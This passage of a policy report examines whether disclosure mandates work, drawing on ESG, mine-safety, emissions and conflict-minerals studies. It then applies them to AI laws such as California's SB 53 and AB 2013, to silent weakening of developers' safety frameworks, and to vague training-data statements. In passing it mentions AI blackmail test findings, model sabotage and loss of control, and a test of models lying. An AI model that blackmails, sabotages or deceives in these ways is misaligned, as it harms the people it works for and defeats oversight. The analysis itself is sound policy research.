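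Auditors matter less directly because they check a company's accounts, not whether its warnings are true. But audited accounts give readers reliable numbers to compare with the warnings. California and New York have no equivalent audit for AI developers' test results, and whether outside checks would make those results reliable depends on who does the checking.

Investors also have money at stake, and researchers can test companies' words against share prices, which made the studies above possible. Nobody can run the equivalent test on catastrophic AI risk because the catastrophes have not happened, and a developer that discloses little may avoid one for years by luck. That makes it harder to punish an empty report and to show that a candid one was worth writing.

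Outside researchers can often check an AI developer's claims by running a published test on a released model, whereas investors can't rerun a company's supply chain to see whether its risk factors were honest. This check works only if the developer has named the test and given the score, and experience with the SEC's rules suggests companies won't reliably do that just because they're told to avoid boilerplate.

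## What ESG and supply-chain reporting mandates achieved

Securities rules mostly protect investors, who can sell their shares if they dislike what they read, while AI safety rules mostly protect people who have no dealings with the developer. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting mandates are closer to AI safety rules, because lawmakers often pass them to protect workers, people who live near a factory, or victims of a distant war. Researchers can also test these mandates by checking whether injuries or emissions fell once companies had to report them.

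*Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019) reviews the research on these mandates, treating corporate social responsibility (CSR), sustainability and ESG as much the same subject. Most of the studies it covers find that companies change their conduct when they have to report on it, usually with some loss of profit or productivity. But Christensen, Hail and Leuz expect a broad mandate to increase boilerplate, which is already common in these reports. They note that the encouraging studies mostly concern narrow duties to report specific items, so the results may not carry over to broad ones.

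### Better-informed investors, but not always franker reports

*The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) covers 17,680 companies in 65 countries from 2002 to 2020, a period in which 38 of those countries introduced ESG disclosure mandates. It examines how easily investors could trade a company's shares, partly through the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. Traders widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. After a mandate, spreads narrowed by 8.4%. By comparison, the European Union's adoption of common accounting standards narrowed them by around 17%.

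Trading conditions improved almost three times as much where a government had issued the rules as where a stock exchange had, and about 50% more where companies had to comply than where they could instead explain why they hadn't. Companies that had already published sustainability reports gained less, which fits the evidence from securities law that mandates help most where companies had not been disclosing. In a 2021 draft of the study, the researchers also reported that ESG disclosure became more available and improved in quality, especially among companies with poor ESG records, and that damaging incidents became less likely.

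Trading had begun to get easier before some of the mandates took effect, but that early trend disappeared when the researchers left out countries with voluntary schemes and used a more closely matched comparison group. The mandates therefore probably caused some of the improvement. A narrower bid-ask spread shows only that traders felt better informed, not that companies had disclosed bad news.

Studies that compared company reports with known bad news found poor disclosure. Christensen, Hail and Leuz cite Peters and Romi (2013), who found that in 72% of cases US companies did not disclose Environmental Protection Agency fines above the threshold at which SEC rules require disclosure. Boiral (2013) examined voluntary sustainability reports from a small set of energy and mining companies. The reports had earned the top grades of A or A+, but they failed to properly discuss 90% of significant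 negative events, such as major spills and conflicts with local residents.

The 72% figure suggests that precise rules are not enough. The SEC's rule concerned a definite event involving a sum of money, and most companies still did not comply.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

US mine operators have long had to report safety information to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes it online. The 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act made mine owners registered with the SEC repeat their records of injuries and safety citations in their annual and quarterly reports. They also had to file a separate notice whenever they received an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious breach.

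The Dodd-Frank Act required some mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public, so researchers could isolate the effect of moving them there. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to the rule with mines whose owners were not. *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, reports that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9% relative to mines exempt from the rule.

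According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners and measured citations per hour of inspection, so the figure wouldn't fall merely because inspectors visited less often. A company might under-report its injuries, but inspectors write the citations, so a fall in both reported injuries and citations is hard to explain as a change in reporting.

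The pressure seems to have come from investors. The median fall in a company's share price was 1.4 percentage points larger when a citation appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the government website than when it appeared on the website alone. After an imminent danger order, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much if the company had filed a notice, and socially responsible funds reacted especially strongly.

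Much like the old mine records, an AI developer's system card is open to anyone, but few people with money at stake know where to look or what the numbers mean. SB 53 leaves each document on the developer's own website. The mine study suggests that more people would act on the information if California instead listed a few figures for every developer in one place, though those figures would first have to mean the same thing at each company.

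### Factory emissions, measured and then published

The EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required large industrial facilities to measure their emissions since 2010. In its first year it covered more than 6,200 facilities, which produced about half of all US emissions. Facilities report each gas separately, often down to the individual boiler or furnace, using methods the EPA prescribes. The agency published the first data in January 2012, two years after facilities began measuring.

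Tomar (2022), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing emissions since 2004, and found that American emissions fell by 7.9% after their data was published. Companies also raised their capital spending, which suggests they cut emissions by investing in cleaner equipment. Tomar found no sign that they had done so by producing less or moving production abroad.

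Measuring emissions and reporting them privately does not seem to have reduced them. Tomar estimated what the facilities had emitted in 2008 and 2009, before anyone recorded it, and found no significant fall when they began reporting privately to the EPA. Because this finding relies on modelled figures for those two years, it is weaker than the study's main result. Still, it suggests that the internal risk summaries that go only to state officials under SB 53, and the confidential Model Reports under the EU Code, may change little unless officials act on them. The EPA was gathering data for possible future rules, whereas the EU's AI Office already has enforcement powers.

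The most likely reason for the cut is that managers compared their facilities with their rivals'. The spread of emissions within each industry narrowed by 20–31% after the data were published. A facility's rank among its peers predicted how much it later cut emissions, but only when Tomar calculated the rank from data managers could have seen at the time. In a comment on the EPA's proposal to reconsider the program, the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law cites the agency's own description of the data as a way for businesses to compare facilities and find savings.

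Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public. The cuts were larger where a facility's senators favored action on climate change, which suggests that companies worried about future laws. Under a voluntary system, that worry gives companies a reason not to disclose findings like those of the blackmail test. Because the EPA published everyone's emissions, worried companies couldn't stay silent and could only improve their figures.

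A company could also move its emissions to plants outside the program, which covers power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that covered plants cut their emission rates by about 7%, but that companies that also owned exempt plants shifted emissions to them, largely erasing the reduction across those companies as a whole. A developer could similarly keep its riskiest model for internal use, which SB 53 exempts from public reports.

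### Conflict minerals: a decade of not knowing

The Dodd-Frank Act also required companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups finance themselves by selling and taxing minerals. Congress hoped that companies would stop buying from those groups once they had to report on their suppliers. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that the law has no penalty for a company that reports it has been funding the conflict.

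Companies filed their first conflict minerals reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed a sample and found that 99% of companies had asked where their minerals came from, but most could not determine the source. Kim and Davis (2016), cited by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, found that 80% of more than 1,300 companies could not say whether their products contained conflict minerals, and only 1% could say with certainty that they did not.

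A company that honestly doesn't know can still have complied, so the earlier 80% figure doesn't measure lawbreaking. *Digging for Transparency* (2017), by Global Witness and Amnesty International, did assess compliance, and concluded that almost 80% of the companies it analyzed had done less than the legal minimum. About 85% had not contacted the smelters or refiners that processed their minerals. Both groups are campaigners and read the law strictly, but contacting a smelter is a fairly basic step.

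The reports improved for a while. In 2015, 23% of companies could determine the origin of their minerals after investigating; in 2016, GAO put the figure at 39%. Then in April 2017, according to JD Supra, SEC staff said companies would not face enforcement if they made a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin and filed only the short form. JD Supra also described a review that found no appreciable improvement over the previous year in how often companies identified smelters and countries of origin. By 2022, 53% of companies that investigated further still couldn't determine the origin, and the number of companies filing had dropped from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005.

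The conflict minerals rule was meant to change conduct in the Congo, and its results there are worse. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. According to *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Haven’t Brought Peace to the DRC* (2024), the data indicated that the rule had contributed to the spread of violence at some mines.

### Modern slavery: the right to report nothing

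The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. The Act suggests topics for the statement but doesn't require any of them, and a company can comply by stating that it took no steps. Critics found nearly the same loophole in SB 53.

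In 2017 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre examined the first year of statements under the UK Modern Slavery Act by companies in the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed firms. Christensen, Hail and Leuz note that it found widespread boilerplate that satisfied the law only formally. In 2019 an independent review commissioned by the government estimated that about 40% of the businesses covered were not complying. The Act has no fines. A minister can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but the company would still choose the content.

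FTSE 100 companies are large and have reputations to protect, so they should have reported better than most. Unlike Britain, California can at least fine a large AI developer that publishes nothing.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The studies suggest that reporting mandates tended to work better when they required numbers than when they required prose. Mine owners and factories had to report quantities that someone else had defined, and the public could compare companies. Under the conflict-minerals and modern-slavery rules, companies described their efforts in their own words. The British government's emissions reporting rule for companies, which also required numbers, was another success. The companies it covered cut emissions by 14% to 18% more than others did. Their production costs rose by 9%, but they recovered most of the increase through higher sales.

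But some broad duties have also changed companies' conduct. In 2008 two Chinese stock exchanges required some of their listed companies to publish reports on a wide range of social topics, and industrial wastewater and sulfur dioxide pollution then fell in cities with more of those companies. An EU directive on non-financial reporting, which has covered large companies since 2017, led them to expand their CSR activities even before it came into force, and companies that had been doing least responded most. Both studies, reviewed by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, mean that a narrative duty won't necessarily fail, though the Chinese study measured pollution by city, so its data don't link the decline to the content of any one report.

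The two sets of cases also differ in what companies could know. A mine owner has its own injury records, but a phone maker may be many suppliers away from the mine that produced its tantalum and cannot make every supplier in between answer. Conflict-minerals reports were empty partly because companies lacked the information, which no change of format would have fixed. In this respect AI developers resemble the mine owners, because they run their own tests and hold the results.

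There is limited direct evidence that outside verification makes mandates more effective. Under the EPA's emissions reporting program, facilities certify their own reports, and the agency runs electronic checks and queries anything odd. When Tomar wrote, the EPA had never taken enforcement action under the program, although it could impose fines of up to $37,500 a day. Krueger and colleagues found only weak evidence that ESG mandates worked better in countries with stronger legal institutions, and social norms seemed to matter more. They suspect that regulators and auditors lacked experience with this kind of information. Christensen, Hail and Leuz argue that an effective regime needs both private auditors and public enforcement, but they base this mostly on financial reporting. The mine data do have a form of outside check, since government inspectors issue the citations.

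A well-defined measure may reduce the need for auditing. If the EPA knows how much fuel a boiler burned, it can calculate roughly how much carbon dioxide the boiler emitted, so it is likely to notice a false report. No similar calculation can check a claim that a model is unlikely to help a terrorist.

The case for an audience able to act is stronger. Investors could sell shares in a company with a dangerous mine, and managers could copy a cleaner rival. Consumers would struggle to tell a good modern-slavery statement from a bad one, and Christensen, Hail and Leuz doubt that people who can't understand a disclosure will put sensible pressure on anyone. The most capable readers of AI disclosures are probably competing developers, who employ people who understand the tests. They could learn from one another's failures, much as the factories did, if the tests were similar enough to compare.

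Incomplete coverage can undo these effects. When the EU and Canada made oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they paid foreign governments, the companies paid more for extraction rights but obtained fewer licenses than competitors outside the rules, and some investment moved to those competitors. SEC-registered owners also closed dangerous mines more often than unregistered owners did. Lawmakers may have wanted dangerous mines to close, but they did not want risky work to move to companies that report nothing.

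### The retreat since 2024

Governments have since scaled back some of the most ambitious mandates. The EU had planned to extend its 2017 directive to roughly 50,000 companies, with detailed common standards and compulsory outside assurance, which was close to what the research recommends. After companies complained about the cost, the European Commission proposed in February 2025 to exempt about 80% of those 50,000. That December, negotiators agreed to cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. They kept the principle of common standards but planned to require fewer data points.

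In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it the next month after opponents sued, and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it. Specific rules are most likely to inform readers, but they also give companies the clearest reason to object. Cost is a weaker objection to frontier AI rules, which cover about a dozen rich companies in one industry, than it was to rules covering 50,000 businesses of every kind.

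### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

Companies have a constitutional objection too. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, although courts are generally more tolerant of duties to state plain facts than of duties to express a view. A federal appeals court struck down part of the conflict-minerals rule on this ground, holding that the SEC couldn't make companies describe their own products as not having been found conflict-free.

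California passed two climate laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit gave them a partial victory on 9 November 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

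The judges let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). They held that requiring the risk reports, or figures for emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain (which would have been due from 2027), probably violates the First Amendment. The ruling only decided whether to block the laws while the case continues, so the final outcome could differ. The first emissions reports were due the day after the ruling, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

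That court has not heard a challenge to SB 53, but a developer bringing one there could now cite a precedent. A frontier AI framework seems closer to a climate-risk report than to an emissions figure. California could reply that a framework describes what the developer does with its own product, and that the state has a stronger interest in preventing mass casualties than in informing investors. A duty to report test scores would probably be easier to defend, because the scores are facts about the developer's own work.

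## How safety frameworks changed when they became legal documents

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI counted eleven other companies that had followed by March 2026. Since SB 53 took effect in January, California has been able to enforce some of these documents, so their revisions offer an early test of whether companies promise less once their promises are binding. The test is rough because companies were already rewriting their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, before the law took effect.

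### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI sabotage or loss of control. The company also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), it described the policy as voluntary and as its view of best practice, which might go beyond the law or differ from it.

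The two documents use different thresholds for serious harm. The compliance framework's threshold, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is near the statutory one of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the scaling policy, Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. It wrote that it wanted to keep the policy focused on those harms and would meet its legal duties through separate documents. That is a sensible reason for having two documents, but the stricter promises ended up in the one that SB 53 doesn't oblige Anthropic to follow. Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy two months after publishing the compliance framework.

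The table compares the compliance framework with the scaling policy before and after that rewrite. The compliance column relies on extracts published by the Future of Life Institute and by Zhu (2026) in *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change.

| | Scaling policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Scaling policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Compliance framework (2026 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for AI that does AI research | Fully automates an entry-level remote researcher's job; a higher one for dramatically faster progress | Compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | A tier for automated research, under sabotage and loss of control |
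| Required safeguards | Pause training until the required security is in place | Keep current protections; stronger ones are mostly recommendations to the whole industry | An approach to mitigation for each kind of risk |
| Third-party review | Plans for security audits, with independent testing by expert attackers | Required for a risk report on a highly capable model if the public version is heavily redacted; yearly check of procedures | Security controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed" |

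The compliance framework is legally enforceable, but its promises are less specific than those in the old scaling policy. It covers more kinds of risk than the new scaling policy, Version 3.0, which removed radiological and nuclear risks and stopped mentioning cyber operations. GovAI found no explanation for these changes and suggested that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to be catastrophic in the policy's sense. All three remain in the compliance framework, apparently because SB 53 names them.

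### What version 3.0 changed

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to monitor each model during training. If the model became as capable as one that needed stronger security, it would stop training until that security was ready. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved security strong enough to stop hackers working for a powerful state into the industry recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when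 it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Neither promise applies if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, which is roughly the situation the new version was meant to prepare for.

Anthropic added two new documents in exchange. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses how dangerous the company's models are overall and whether their benefits justify the risk. It covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. SB 53 requires developers to send summaries of internal risk to state officials in confidence, so Anthropic has volunteered more disclosure than the law requires while promising less about its conduct.

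Anthropic's policy requires outside review of these reports only if the model could dramatically speed up AI research and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's own executives, board or trustees decide whether the report leaves out such information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. GovAI describes the company as "grading its own homework" when no outside review is required.

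### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. He summarized the main change as Anthropic no longer ruling out the release of a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index said that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

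Anthropic argued in its defense that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. It said that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the old policy had worked when its goals were difficult but achievable, as when it pushed the company to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The next level of safeguards would have required protecting models from state-backed hackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

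Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on extra protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its model was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He feared that a company that paused when the evidence was this unclear would seem to be raising a false alarm.

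He had felt pressure to find that models were below the danger thresholds, and he expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write now that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't trigger a pause. A common legal minimum is supposed to make candor easier by binding rivals, whereas Anthropic has tried to make it easier by removing the consequences. That may work, but a finding with no consequences also gives readers less reason to pay attention. GovAI expects that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would alarm people less than a pause would.

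Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its policy was binding, although the company always kept the right to revise it. GovAI, which largely accepts Anthropic's reasoning, argues that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that frontier developers be required to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to a government agency with authority to act on them.

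Competition explains Anthropic's retreat from its safety commitments better than legal exposure does. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky bases their defense of the changes on fear of SB 53, and the retreat began long before the law. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a general commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in its changelog.

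### How much changed without notice

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning commitments. Zhu's study, published in September 2026, tries to measure how much companies disclose when they abandon commitments. It collects 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy in which the developers explained their revisions. Seven developers had published more than one labeled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

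A commitment is any statement that the company will, may or already does follow some practice. Zhu checked each commitment in the older version against the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly they were bound, what they would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording that changed none of these was not material.

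The last step was to check whether someone reading only the company's own explanation would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the explanation pointed to the right kind of commitment but not to the direction or substance of the change, the change was partially announced. Otherwise, it was silent. The strict silent revision rate counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't.

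Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic announced 28 of the changes, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. That means 31% were not announced at all, and 67% were not fully announced.

Anthropic announced the end of its promise to pause training and explained the change at length. It only partly announced a change to when it must run a full risk assessment. Version 2.2 required one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic's post gave the new schedule for Risk Reports but did not mention that the fourfold trigger was gone. The unannounced changes included dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also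 replaced its detailed plans for security audits with a general statement in the compliance framework, and its explanation did not tell readers where to find it. This last change is what critics of mandates would expect when a promise moves into a legal document.

Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, including every one since version 3.0, but not of 3.0 itself. That version was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy might have been nearly all markings, and a list of changed commitments would have helped readers more.

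| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
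| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. Zhu also traced four revisions by xAI, which published no explanation of any of them. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Counting the 173 new commitments as changes lowers that share to about 48%.

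On the strict reading, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, against 52% of strengthenings. Zhu connects this gap to Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling. But on the lenient reading the gap almost vanishes, at 33% against 30%. Companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show what caused the difference. The later group includes Anthropic's voluntary policy and the framework of Naver, a South Korean company that the Act may not cover. Without those two, the later rate is 66%, so they don't explain why it is high. The share of changes that weakened commitments fell from 78% before the law to 72% after it, which gives little support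 to the idea that legal liability led companies to weaken their commitments.

The study's largest weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the checks, so an Anthropic product helped to judge the documents of Anthropic and its rivals. Zhu settled the disagreements. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change had been announced was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Re-examining disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is more robust. It's still unclear whether two-thirds is unusual, because nobody has measured other industries this way, and leaving a change out of a changelog doesn't prove that a company meant to hide it.

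### Where the law left a mark

Microsoft's revision is the clearest case of a legal minimum replacing a stricter commitment. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both call for a review at least once a year.

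Anthropic's compliance framework shows how uninformative a justification can be. Six days after publishing version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic revised the framework's risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". That explanation could apply to any revision by any developer. Readers who didn't save the old text can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser, because Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its website. The July revision changed the threshold for automated research to match version 3.4 of the scaling policy. In that case the enforceable document followed the voluntary one, so a company that loosens its voluntary policy can later change its legal framework to match.

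xAI may have done less than the law requires. It published a new framework two days before SB 53 took effect and replaced it on 30 June 2026. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The earlier text allowed deployment only if a model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The new one has a general criterion for judging whether risks are acceptable. Zhu found no published justification of the kind SB 53 requires for a material change. Unless xAI published one elsewhere, or could persuade a court that 44 such changes weren't material to the framework as a whole, it appears to have broken the Act.

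### Fuller frameworks, middling grades

Some frameworks shrank, but Meta's grew. Its April 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, and weakened, removed or relocated 11. The framework now covers loss of control and lists radiological and nuclear risks as areas to study. This fits the evidence from securities law, where the companies that had disclosed least expanded their disclosures most once disclosure became compulsory. Meta also softened an important promise, changing its instruction for models that cross the "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It stated this change openly in its changelog.

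That was an improvement on March 2025, when Meta replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The altered text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks.

Google DeepMind's version 3.1, also from April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened and had the lowest silent revision rate in the study. But on the strict reading, all six weakenings were silent, compared with two of the ten strengthenings.

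The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, grades the quality of the frameworks, not how they changed. Seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F, since none of these four had published a framework of its own. Anthropic came first, even though the reviewers criticized its retreat, because its framework was still the most detailed. xAI's grade may not reflect its newer framework, because the index's grading sheets list the August 2025 version, which xAI had replaced that December.

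The institute concluded that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group and that Meta's board has no stated power over releases. They also found that all the leading developers had made strict safeguards depend on what competitors do. Few danger thresholds were numerical, so the public had little way to judge when a company should act.

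Some of that vagueness may be honest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to translate the companies' differing thresholds into numbers an auditor could check, and concludes that the evidence needed to set a defensible number for biological risk doesn't exist yet. But missing evidence can't excuse deleting a number a company had already published. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, DeepMind removed the example of a twofold speed-up over 2020–2024 rates from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The new text refers only to "historical rates", and DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

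## What model reports and training-data statements reveal

Safety frameworks are mostly promises about the future, so some of their vagueness may be honest. Companies have less excuse for being vague about their training data, because they collected, bought or generated it and can count it. A separate California law, AB 2013, has required them to describe that data since 1 January 2026, and the resulting statements are the clearest boilerplate that an AI disclosure law has produced.

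### Twelve topics, thin answers

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems (those that produce text, images, audio or video) that developers have offered to Californians since 2022. It has no size threshold, so it reaches far more companies than SB 53. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites, including a "high-level summary of the datasets". That summary must address twelve topics, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The table lists six of them alongside what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote.

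| Topic in AB 2013 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners' data, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data | The same broad categories, with a mention of its web crawler |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Data that "may be protected by copyright" | "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" |
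| Collection period | From "approximately 2018", continuing | Varies by model; see the system cards |
| Date of first use | 2021 | None given |
| Aggregate consumer information | "some of our data may include" it | May include it "to the extent such information is present" |

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. To explain how the data serves each system's purpose, OpenAI wrote that the data helps its systems "enhance human creativity, advance scientific discovery and medical research".

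Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the topics one by one, but the extra length adds few facts. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, an article in The Midas Project's newsletter, estimates that its figure of "billions of tokens" is between ten thousand and a million times too low. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest public model. The statement also seems to omit the printed books Anthropic bought and scanned, unless the company counts them as data from commercial suppliers.

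Johnston looked closely at Anthropic's statement because a detection tool rated it entirely AI-generated. Whether AI wrote it matters less than whether it could have been written without knowing anything about Anthropic, which would make it boilerplate. Johnston asked Claude to write a deliberately vague statement for an imaginary AI company, giving it only the statute and the industry's usual practices, and several phrases came out nearly identical to Anthropic's. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's statement may be better than any of its peers'.

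Smaller developers wrote in the same way. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists the company's sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", a description that fits almost every language model on the market.

The law doesn't seem to have caused this vagueness. Researchers at Stanford CRFM had already looked for Anthropic's data sources for a 2025 index of company transparency. Their *Anthropic Transparency Report* records a privacy page that described a "general-purpose web crawler" following "industry-standard practices" and gave no specific sources for Claude 4. Anthropic later used much the same language in its statement for California.

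### Why a vague answer was the sensible one

The statute doesn't define "high-level summary", and a developer can apply the phrase to each of the twelve topics separately. As of January 2026, California had issued no guidance on how much detail was enough. Goodwin reported that many developers were waiting to see what the largest companies wrote. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) predicted that those first statements would become the working standard for everyone else. Once the best-known companies have published generic statements, a smaller one has little reason to be the first to name its datasets.

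AB 2013 also has no provision for trade secrets. SB 53's redaction rules let readers know that something is missing. Under AB 2013, a developer can protect a secret only by leaving it out, and readers can't tell whether a detail was omitted for secrecy or through carelessness.

The law sets no fine of its own and names no agency to enforce it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect it to be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose itself cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. But an honest disclosure about copyrighted material could help a plaintiff win a copyright suit, and Anthropic settled one such case, over pirated books, for $1.5 billion. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer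 to break the disclosure law.

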